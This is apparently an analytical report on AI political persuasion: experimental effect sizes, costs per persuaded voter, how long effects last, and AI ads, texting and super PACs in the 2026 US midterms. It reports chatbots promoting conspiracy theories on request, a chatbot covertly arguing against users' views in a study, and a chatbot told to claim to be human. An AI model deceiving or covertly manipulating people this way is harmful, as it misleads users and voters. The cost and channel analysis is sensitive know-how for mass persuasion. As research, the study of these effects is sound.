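The models also differed in how often they promoted the conspiracy theories on request. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually did, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 did so only about a fifth of the time and more often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. A customer who can afford to build a private model, or adapt an open one, can avoid such refusals.

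### From opinions to donations and petitions

Changing an opinion is less useful to a campaign if nobody acts on it. In their final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional canvasser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

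Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a more political request in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. Their chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, which meant entering a name and email address on another website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

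Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The effect on opinions was largest among people who didn't already support the cause, while the effect on signing was largest among those who did.

This could affect how much political influence money has relative to numbers of supporters. An organisation with many sympathisers but little cash, such as a tenants' union, mostly needs to get people who already agree with it to act. A company seeking an unpopular policy has few sympathisers to mobilise, so it has to change minds. If AI is also good at raising small donations, it could help groups without a billionaire backer fund their campaigns. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is far easier than paying monthly dues, and a signature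 is worth much less than a vote.

### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the conversations. News Central TV reports that about a third remained in the American election experiment.

The longest follow-up is from the study comparing AI with expert human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

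One conversation still had a notable lasting effect of 1.9 points, which makes it unlikely that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But most of the initial effect fades, as it does with early television ads, so a campaign would have to hold its conversations close to the vote or repeat them.

Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect or whether people get tired of them. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most studies use simplified one-off tests, such as asking people to rate a single message.

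### Paid listeners and missing opponents

Participants in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. That suggests they found the conversations interesting, but people who sign up for paid surveys are probably more willing than most voters to discuss politics with a stranger. So the experiments can't show how many people would talk to a campaign's chatbot at home.

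Campaigns could instead use short AI-written messages, which take less of people's attention than conversations. In the *Science* study, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 6.9 points, about two thirds as much as a conversation with the model. If that ratio held outside surveys, sending short messages to many people would often work better than trying to start conversations with a few. But the participants were paid to read, and people ignore most leaflets.

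Participants in these experiments also usually hear only one side, whereas in an election or a policy fight they may hear the opposite case the next day. Costello and colleagues came closest to testing this by having a second chatbot correct the false claims of one that had promoted a conspiracy theory. In their first experiment, the promotion raised belief by 13.6 points and the correction then lowered it by 19.2. A reply can evidently undo the damage, at least when it comes immediately and the first argument relied on false claims. A selective but truthful argument would be harder to counter.

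The opponent also has to reach the same people. Suppose a rich campaign talks to half the voters in a district and its rival can afford to talk to only 5%. If neither knows whom the other has contacted, 95% of the people who hear the rich campaign's case won't hear a reply from the rival's chatbot. The one-sided experiment is fairly realistic for those voters.

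## What it costs to persuade a voter with AI

A campaign that uses a chatbot has to pay to find people who are willing to talk and to run the conversations. Chen, Kalla and four colleagues estimated both costs in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the 2025 study that found Claude about as persuasive as campaign ads. They calculated that a chatbot persuades a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for advertising. (The published version gives $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*.) This comparison depends heavily on one assumption about advertising, though commentators often quote the figures as evidence that AI makes persuasion cheaper.

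### Where the figures come from

Both estimates start from the same experiment. In December 2024 the researchers recruited 5,198 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and tried to win support for lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy, and others chatted with Claude. In both groups, support rose by about 13 percentage points straight away and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The cost estimates use the 5-point increase.

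For advertising, campaign practitioners told the researchers that 1,000 views of a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip had cost about $50 in the 2024 election, or 5 cents a view. The researchers assumed that only 1% of the survey effect would survive in ordinary life:

*cost per persuaded voter = $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100*

Recruiting people to talk to a chatbot cost much more than running the conversations, which cost about 5 cents each. The first Meta ads, which invited people to chat with an AI, cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or about $3.63 each. Offering $1 for taking part produced 102 conversations for $96.35 in ads and $168 in gift cards, or about $2.59 each. On Prolific, a site that recruits paid study participants, a conversation costs about $2.39, including the participant's pay and the site's fees.

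| How the campaign finds people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ads, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column shows the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05, because the researchers assumed that a chatbot would keep its full 5-point effect outside the survey.

The AI accounts for only 5 cents of the $3.68, so making it free would reduce the $74 to about $73. Almost all the money is spent on exposure, as in the invented texting campaign once AI had replaced the staff.

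### How much depends on the field discount

The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate the field discount. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

If a view costs 5 cents and the effect is 5 points, persuading a voter by advertising costs $1 divided by the field discount.

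| Share of the ad's effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|
| 1% (the researchers' assumption) | $100 |
| 1.4% | about $74, the same as the most expensive chatbot option |
| 2.1% | about $48, the same as the cheapest |
| 14% (the median expert) | $7 |
| 60% (the most optimistic expert) | $1.67 |

Advertising is therefore cheaper than any of the chatbot options if more than about 2% of its effect survives. The price of a view matters just as much. According to Google's data, these ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, far below the practitioners' $50. At Google's prices, advertising would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if only 1% of its effect survived.

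But $7 per vote is hard to believe. At that price, a $10 million advertising campaign would win 1.4 million votes, and television studies find far smaller effects. The earlier comparison between televised ads and ads shown in surveys implies a field discount of very roughly 1% to 3%. That range includes the break-even points in the table, so we can't use it to determine which method is cheaper.

The $100 advertising estimate also combines the price of an ordinary campaign ad, which typically lasts 30 or 60 seconds, with the effect of a three-minute video that the researchers chose because it had worked unusually well before. In this respect the estimate is probably too low.

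### Would a chatbot keep its full effect?

Assuming no loss is fairly reasonable for Prolific, because a campaign would be paying the same kind of people to have the same kind of conversation. It's less reasonable for Meta, because the researchers counted a Meta conversation if the user made a single statement, whereas the median participant in the experiment replied four times and typed about 100 words. Only 73 of the 102 people who responded to the paid ad made at least two statements. Counting only them raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

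Based on transcripts, the researchers thought Prolific users were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people they found on Meta. Hedrih adds that participants knew they were talking to an AI as part of a scientific study, which may have made the AI seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would. If conversations with people recruited through unpaid Meta ads were half as effective as those in the experiment, the $74 cost would rise to $147.

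These estimates also leave out the cost of preparation. The researchers based the chatbot's instructions on training materials from earlier canvassing experiments and ran four pilot studies. That work would add almost nothing to a national campaign's cost per voter, but it could take up a large share of the budget of a tenants' group.

### From opinions to votes

The "persuaded voters" in these estimates are people who changed their answer about tuition fees, and few of them would vote differently because of it. The effects also vary between experiments. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that conversations with chatbots had an average effect of 3.5 percentage points. With an effect of that size and conversations at $2.39 each, each changed opinion would cost $68, before any of the effect fades.

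We can roughly estimate the cost of an actual vote from the American election experiment. About one in 25 respondents reported changing their voting intention, and about a third of the effect lasted. If we treat those changes as net gains for the chatbot's candidate, one conversation produces about 0.013 lasting votes. At $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation, each lasting vote costs roughly $180 to $275.

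The estimated cost per vote for a chatbot is less than the $365 that television costs per vote in a presidential race. But the television figure comes from real election results, while the chatbot figure holds only if the effect is as large outside the survey as in it. If half the effect disappeared, a vote would cost about $360 to $550. AI therefore looks roughly competitive with television in presidential races, but the evidence doesn't show that it's much cheaper.

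### How quickly the cheap channels fill up

A campaign can buy conversations at $2.39 each only until it runs out of people to talk to. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would cost about $263,000 and change about 5,500 opinions, spread across the country.

Meta has far more users, but few of them want to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people the paid ad reached, fewer than 1% made two or more statements to the chatbot. The table shows what each channel could produce at the rates the researchers observed or assumed.

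| Channel | Audience | People persuaded | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | All 110,000 US users | 5,500 | $263,000 |
| Meta ads offering $1 | 130 million people, about half of US adults | 57,000 | about $4.2 million |
| YouTube ads for a month | 42 million viewers | 21,000 | $2.1 million |

The researchers describe YouTube advertising as easier to scale, although this table shows more people persuaded through Meta. Meta's lead is partly due to the 1% field discount used for the YouTube figure. At 14%, the same YouTube ads would persuade 294,000 people. A campaign can also show the same viewers another ad next month, whereas people who ignored one invitation to chat will probably ignore the next. The Meta total may be too high, because a university ran the ads and university surveys usually get better response rates than others.

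In a House district with 600,000 adults, showing the paid Meta ad to half of them would lead to only about 2,700 conversations and persuade about 130 people, for just under $10,000. A tenants' group with $5,000 could pay for about half of that. A super PAC with $10 million, 2,000 times as much, could pay for all of it and have almost its entire budget left, but it would have nobody else to talk to at that price, so it would persuade only about twice as many people through this channel.

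A cheap channel that soon reaches its limit therefore suits small budgets better than large ones. It resembles the free units in the contest model. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that cheap chatbots could give campaigns with limited resources the sort of personal contact that used to require large budgets and staff. It also reports that campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online advertising in the 2024 cycle. Offering the paid chatbot to half the country's adults would cost about 0.2% of that.

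Richer campaigns could get around the limit by offering people more than $1. If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points and winning a vote through television ads in a Senate race costs $200, a campaign could pay up to $10 per conversation before television became cheaper per vote. Higher payments would attract some people who ignored the $1 offer, and only well-funded campaigns could afford many of those conversations. If two campaigns bid for the same people, they would also drive up the price for both, which would hurt the poorer one more.

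The richer side keeps its advantage elsewhere even when it runs out of people willing to listen to its chatbot. The super PAC can spend its remaining money on television, where returns stay roughly constant over a much wider range of spending. The chatbot helps the tenants' group narrow the gap by several dozen people, which could decide a council election but would rarely affect a race for Congress.

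### What stronger models change

The original estimates used Claude 3.5, which is now two years old. In a 2025 experiment on the same tuition policy, Chen and colleagues found that newer chatbots had an immediate effect of 20.3 points, compared with about 13 in the original study. If that effect fades at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o, with 36% to 42% left after a month, 7.3 to 8.5 points would remain.

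That would lower the cost per persuaded voter from $48–74 to about $28–50. Advertising would still be cheaper than all the chatbot options if more than about 3.6% of its effect in surveys held up outside them. If 14% held up, as the median expert estimated, a $2.39 conversation would have to lastingly change the minds of a third of participants to match advertising, and no published result comes close to that.

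Talking to voters months before the election could cancel out most of the improvement. In the study comparing AI with expert humans, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. At that rate, the effect of a conversation held in the spring would be about 3 points by November, and the cost would be $80 to $123 per persuaded voter.

More persuasive models would also increase the number of people a campaign could persuade before a channel reached its limit. A campaign could persuade 8,000 to 9,400 people through Prolific instead of 5,500, and 84,000 to 98,000 through Meta instead of 57,000. The number of conversations would stay the same, because people who never open the chat wouldn't see the better arguments. Better models might get more people to open it by writing more appealing invitations, but these experiments didn't test that.

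### Attention as the limit

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuasiveness is the easy part. He says that getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The Meta results support his point about attention, since more than 99% of the people who saw the paid ad never reached a second statement.

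Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, says that people who volunteer for experiments probably hold their opinions less firmly than most voters do, and tend to trust the AI. In 2026, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted by text message replied to its chatbot, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which Tadepalli cites.

Many people already talk to chatbots. The *Framework* study cites an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025, and predicts that the risk will grow as more people use them. It also predicts that chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form something like friendships with them. If so, a chatbot that people already use for work or recipes could persuade them without anyone having to buy their attention.

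### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this idea in a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

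Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer measure of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect (0.36 standard deviations versus 0.034).

The covert effect may be small because people rarely raise economic policy while using a chatbot for other things, which would have given it few chances to argue. Or political arguments may persuade less in a conversation about something else, because the user wants an answer and pays little attention to the politics. If the first explanation is right, a chatbot that brought up politics itself might have a larger effect, but it would also be easier to notice.

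Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. The 21 points show that the participants weren't unusually stubborn, since the same kind of people readily changed their minds once the researchers had arranged the conversation for them.

This is the best evidence so far on whether growing chatbot use solves the problem of exposure, and it suggests that growth alone does little. But the experiment covered one policy over eight weeks, and covert persuasion might work better on subjects people ask about more often. A campaign also can't buy this access to someone else's chatbot the way it buys an ad. The company that runs the chatbot controls that access, and for a company with 100 million users, a 1-point change would be a million people.

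### Persuasion by telephone

Phone calls could reach people who would never click on a chatbot ad. In a study in the journal *PNAS*, Ethan Busby and colleagues recruited about 4,300 American adults through a survey company in May and June 2025 and had an AI call them. Half the participants discussed spending on national defence and the other half aid to the poor. Beforehand, they answered three questions about their issue, such as whether the spending does more harm than good (Dolan 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*).

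*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, describes a study of calls lasting two to three minutes. GPT-4o, using one of 14 synthetic voices, asked people for their opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. On average, people moved towards the AI's position. The study's main question was whether it mattered if the voice sounded male or female, and it made no meaningful difference. People moved further on defence than on aid to the poor, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men.

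An AI caller can evidently persuade people even when it has to speak at roughly human speed, a limit that eliminated text chatbots' advantage over coached debaters. The researchers had told participants that they would be dealing with an AI, although the caller didn't say it was one.

Calling is also unusual because AI could reduce the cost of reaching voters as well as the cost of talking to them. Suppose a paid caller earns $20 an hour and has five three-minute conversations per hour. Each conversation costs $4, but $3 of that pays for the 45 minutes spent dialling people who don't answer. Software can dial many numbers at once for very little money. If AI cut the total cost to 50 cents per conversation and matched the roughly 0.6-point effect of human campaigners late in a general election, the cost per vote would fall from about $670 to about $83.

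Those costs are invented, and the *PNAS* study can't confirm them because its participants had agreed to take part. Strangers might hang up as soon as they realised the caller was a machine. If they didn't, calling would be one of the few ways AI made persuasion much cheaper for large campaigns too, since a district has far more telephones than Prolific users. Every campaign would then have the same reason to call, and people would probably stop answering.

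### How people react to being contacted by AI

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked how people feel about this sort of contact. In February and March 2026, they surveyed 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to discuss it. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would hold the conversation, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

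The table shows how much reactions changed when the campaign used a chatbot instead of a human, mostly on seven-point scales.

| Reaction | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Finding the contact acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

People disliked the chatbot more, but the differences in their willingness to talk to it are indistinguishable from zero. The other differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think willingness may not have dropped because few people wanted to talk to an opposing campaign at all. Average willingness was below the midpoint of the scale in both countries, so it had limited room to fall.

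The participants only imagined the contact, so their answers may not predict whether they would actually reply. The campaign always opposed them on an issue they cared about, and a chatbot from a group they agreed with might annoy them less. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively better to a chatbot than others did, so a chatbot might reach a few people who would turn a canvasser away.

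Once a conversation has started, knowing that the other side is an AI seems to make little difference to how much people are persuaded. In the 2024 tuition experiment, Claude told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human, and its effect on both groups was the same. Any harm to an organisation from using AI openly may therefore come later, as people trust the organisation less and become less willing to answer its next message.

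The loss of trust could also hurt other campaigns. A super PAC that floods a district with AI calls may not mind if people trust it less after election day, because it can close and reopen under another name. Unions and tenants' groups have to keep their reputations, and they often rely on volunteers to knock on doors, which will be harder if neighbours have decided to avoid all campaigns.

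## AI in the 2026 United States midterm campaigns

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI to make advertisements and to hold text-message conversations with voters. Most of the money went to advertisements, but the text conversations more closely resemble the experiments in which chatbots were more persuasive than humans. The evidence on both uses comes from response rates, election results and campaigners' accounts, which show how campaigns used AI more reliably than how many votes it won.

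### AI-made advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, counted at least $187 million spent promoting AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this was over 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. The project's first count, published in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), was $19.7 million, or about 1% of ad spending in congressional and governors' races up to then. By October the total had reached $137 million, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

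Campaigns paid these sums to show the ads, not for AI. The sums are also small compared with spending on ordinary advertising. Spending on Senate races alone approached $500 million in less than three weeks of September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026).

The count is certainly too low. The researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and looked for AI visuals and deepfakes, which are videos of people doing or saying things they never did. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes this method and calls the result an undercount. More than 70% of the AI campaign videos in the report that Rogelberg covers had no disclosure. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, attribute this to patchy state laws. An ad with an AI-written script and a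 few seconds of AI background footage could easily escape notice, so the ads on the list are probably more outlandish than the typical AI ad.

Republican-affiliated groups made about 90% of the ads, according to Deck. Campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). In the best-known case, a deepfake showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, singing a parody song in a dress. A Republican committee called Citizens for Sanity paid a six-figure sum for the campaign built around it, but Talarico won.

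Campaigns acknowledged to Poynter, a journalism institute, that the AI ads hadn't been very effective, according to Tadepalli. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that after heavy Republican losses, the party's strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had a lot left to try. These are opinions from people who had just lost, and they can't separate the effect of the ads from the other causes of the losses.

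AI mainly makes campaign video ads cheaper and faster to produce. There was little reason to expect AI-made ads to work better than others, because viewers still see a short video, and experiments on campaign ads found little difference in effect between kinds of message.

Cheaper ad production can save a poorer campaign a much larger share of its budget. In an invented example, a Senate campaign has $10 million for television and spends $300,000 of it on making ads. If AI made production free, the campaign could buy 3% more airtime, worth about 1,500 votes at the $200 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimate. A council candidate with $20,000 who would otherwise spend $10,000 making one ad could buy twice as much airtime.

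Nobody has shown that campaigns spent the savings on more advertising. The Wesleyan researchers counted the cost of showing the ads but not of making them. Their September total was just under $80 million for the 164 AI-made ads they found, an average of nearly $490,000 each, which is far beyond a council candidate's budget.

### Text conversations with voters

Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). As in the invented texting campaign, the AI therefore replaces staff but doesn't help get the voter to reply.

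One supplier, Convos, started in 2025 with 10 campaigns and had roughly 50 by July 2026, half its target for the year. Its chatbots draw on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, calls the product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". Suppliers say their clients prefer not to talk about using such tools, partly to protect a possible advantage and partly because they don't know how the public will react.

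The largest effort with published figures was in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, an outside group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

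The table compares this with other reported response rates. The costs are based on an invented price of 3 cents per text, with no charge for the AI. The last column is calculated as if every reply led to a full conversation with the lasting 5-point effect from the 2024 tuition experiment.

| Campaign or supplier | Share who replied | Cost per reply | Opinions changed per 100,000 people texted |
|---|---|---|---|
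| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 0.9% | $3.30 | 45 |
| Campaign in the CBS News report | 1.7% | $1.76 | 85 |
| Client of the supplier Akillion | 2% | $1.50 | 100 |
| Clients of the supplier Vector Political | 5–10% | $0.30–0.60 | 250–500 |

Vector Political's reported response rate is doubtful. Marty Santalucia, a partner in the firm, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, but also that 2.5 million texts had produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. These statements could both be true if the firm texted the same people several times, or if it counts only longer exchanges as conversations. Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts.

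If 1% to 2% of texts started a conversation, texting would cost about as much per conversation as the Facebook and Instagram ads that Chen and colleagues tested. In Wisconsin, each changed opinion would have cost $66, within their range of $48 to $74. A different price per text would change the cost of texting, but starting one conversation would still take many texts.

Tadepalli says that in the campaign with the 1.7% response rate, 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 texted. They may not have paid attention the whole time, since people can text while doing other things.

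Texting can raise money as well as change opinions. Subtext, a company that sells a texting product with Akillion, reports that one campaign sent nearly 71,000 texts and received 115 donations. At 3 cents a text, each donation would cost about $18.50, so the average gift would have to exceed that for the campaign to make money.

Response rates may fall further if more campaigns adopt the technology. Jessica Alter, whose non-profit Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until it was overused. A voter in Cleveland said she received up to five messages a day and did not know who was sending them. Many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Alter thinks campaigns should use AI to find new ways to reach people instead of trying to "rescue channels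 that people already hate".

### Rich committees or small campaigns?

Both well-funded and small campaigns used AI in the 2026 midterms. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs* describes AI spending in Texas ranging from six-figure investments by super PACs to software subscriptions costing less than $200. Among the well-funded users was Defend Our Courts, an outside group that had raised $5 million for court elections in Pennsylvania the year before. Among the smaller campaigns was that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a bill against unwanted data centres, but he still used AI chatbots to text voters.

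Candidates like Parsi may have the most to gain. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* argues that AI makes the biggest difference to challengers of incumbents in safe seats, who can use it as a tool and as a way to get publicity. For example, Jason Palmer, a little-known Democrat, relied heavily on AI avatars and beat Joe Biden in American Samoa's 2024 primary. But that publicity goes to whoever uses AI this way first, and a candidate who starts 30 points behind can gain a lot from AI and still lose.

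A congressional campaign in California's primary provides the clearest evidence of a saving. Its two-person engineering team built software for canvassing, calls and data analysis, and the campaign made 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. According to Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026), campaigns with similar budgets could not have done this two years earlier. That suggests the campaign used the saving to make more calls rather than to spend less. This is a single case, and Higher Ground Labs has an interest in success stories because it invests in Democratic campaign technology.

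Republicans were roughly 20 percentage points ahead of Democrats in adopting AI, according to American Association of Political Consultants figures cited by Higher Ground Labs. Wilson told NPR that the main arguments against AI, about its environmental impact and its effect on jobs and unions, matter more to Democrats. Some suppliers to progressives also refuse to sell AI. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which does organising and fundraising for progressive groups, said the risk of a chatbot giving false information in a candidate's name outweighed the benefits.

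Reluctance to use AI could have the same effect as unequal access. For example, a union might refuse to use a chatbot on principle while the company opposing it has no objection. That difference would not come from either side's budget, and it could disappear by the next election.

### Can the results show whether AI persuaded anyone?

Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has worked in experiments but not in real elections. If AI messages had been changing minds, he says, there should have been a late swing towards the side that sent most of them, which polls would have partly missed. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI ads, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. He adds that voters rarely replied to campaign chatbots and that foreign influence operations using AI have attracted little attention.

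The polling part of this argument is weak. Polls go wrong for many reasons, such as reaching too few of one party's supporters or misjudging who will turn out. A four-point error in the Democrats' favour could easily hide a one-point gain for Republicans from AI. Polls would also pick up most successful persuasion before election day. If an AI ad won someone over to the Republicans in September and they didn't change their mind, a poll in late October would already count them as a Republican voter. Comparing polls with results can therefore detect only persuasion that came after the last polls or affected people the polls didn't reach.

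Republicans were also ahead in ordinary advertising. In Senate races between 28 September and 11 October, spending on behalf of Republicans was $267 million, compared with $196 million for Democrats, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). Losing despite spending more on AI ads therefore doesn't prove that AI ads don't work. The same reasoning would imply that television ads don't work, but the studies of neighbouring counties show that they win a small number of votes.

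The advertising totals are also very weak evidence about AI conversations. An AI-made attack ad is a one-way message, while the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters tested long typed exchanges full of facts. Campaigns held far fewer of those exchanges than they showed ads, so most of the money in Tadepalli's comparison was spent on something the experiments hadn't tested.

A realistic effect of AI would be too small to detect in the election results, given that the polls were wrong by four points. If Republicans accounted for 90% of spending on AI advertising, their lead was about $150 million. At $200 per vote, that much ordinary advertising would win about 750,000 votes, or 0.75% of the total if 100 million people voted. If using AI made the ads a fifth more persuasive, it would add 150,000 votes, or 0.15% of the total.

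The effect of the text conversations would be even harder to detect. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters in a House district, and 1.7% reply. If one in 25 of those who reply changes their vote, as in the American election experiment, the campaign gains 68 votes, less than 0.03% of the total in a race with 250,000 voters. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes research showing that even ordinary political texts, which go to everyone on the list, raise turnout only slightly.

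Comparing the election results of candidates who did and didn't use AI would also be misleading. Long-shot candidates have more reason to try an unproven tool, and attackers are more likely to make deepfakes of strong opponents. Candidates who use AI may therefore tend to lose, and heavily deepfaked candidates may tend to win, even if the technology has no effect. A similar bias makes incumbents' spending look useless, because they spend more when they are at risk of losing.

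Tadepalli's argument from response rates is stronger, because they limit the possible effect however persuasive the AI is. If the Wisconsin chatbot had converted everyone who replied, it would have won just over 10,000 votes from the 1.1 million people texted. At a more realistic rate of one in 25, it would have won about 400. Taylor won easily, so neither number would have changed the result.

The election is therefore decent evidence that AI persuasion did not have a large effect at the scale campaigns used it, mainly because so few people talked to the chatbots. It doesn't show how persuasive the chatbots were to people who did talk to them, or what would happen if campaigns found a better way to start conversations.

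A randomised test using Kalla and Broockman's placebo method could answer the first of those questions. A supplier could randomly give people who reply either a conversation about the candidate or one about something unrelated, then survey both groups. If everyone answered the survey, about 5,000 people would be enough to detect a 4-point effect, and twice that many replied in Wisconsin alone. Withholding texts from a random group of voters and comparing votes would be impractical, because at the rates in the House example the test would need about 17 million people to detect the difference reliably.

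### The AI industry's super PACs

The AI industry also spent heavily on the midterms, but this spending was separate from AI persuasion. Its super PACs paid for ads, mailers and texts in the usual way, and would have had much the same effect on the election if their money had come from another industry.

Two rival super PAC networks disagree over how to regulate AI. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the source for these details, cites a count of $79 million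 in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described AI companies and their backers as putting hundreds of millions of dollars into the midterms. AI super PACs spent much less than that on congressional races, about 2% of the $3.69 billion that all outside groups spent on them.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running for the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th district. Other counts put that figure slightly above $23 million. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

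Bores came second even though his side spent nearly twice as much as the other. Leading the Future didn't get what it wanted either, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and also campaigned on AI safety, though he had attracted much less attention from the industry. WYSU (2026) reported that the flood of messages seemed mainly to have made Bores better known in a crowded field.

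Attacking Bores could still have been worthwhile as a warning. Sledge says the AI super PACs copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that built up a huge fund and used it to punish unfriendly candidates and reward friendly ones. In Chamon and Kaplan's theory, such threats work even if no one carries them out. But an attack is less frightening to other candidates if it makes its target famous and someone with the same views wins.

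After the primaries, the industry largely stayed out of close races. Sledge calculated in late October that 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

Among competitive races, the network spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. At $200 per vote, that would buy about 24,000 votes, enough to decide only a close race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites.

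The money may still have had some effect despite these losses, since it was a bad year for Republicans generally. But the industry's unpopularity probably made its spending less effective. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Opponents can more easily use a candidate's donors against them when voters already dislike those donors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

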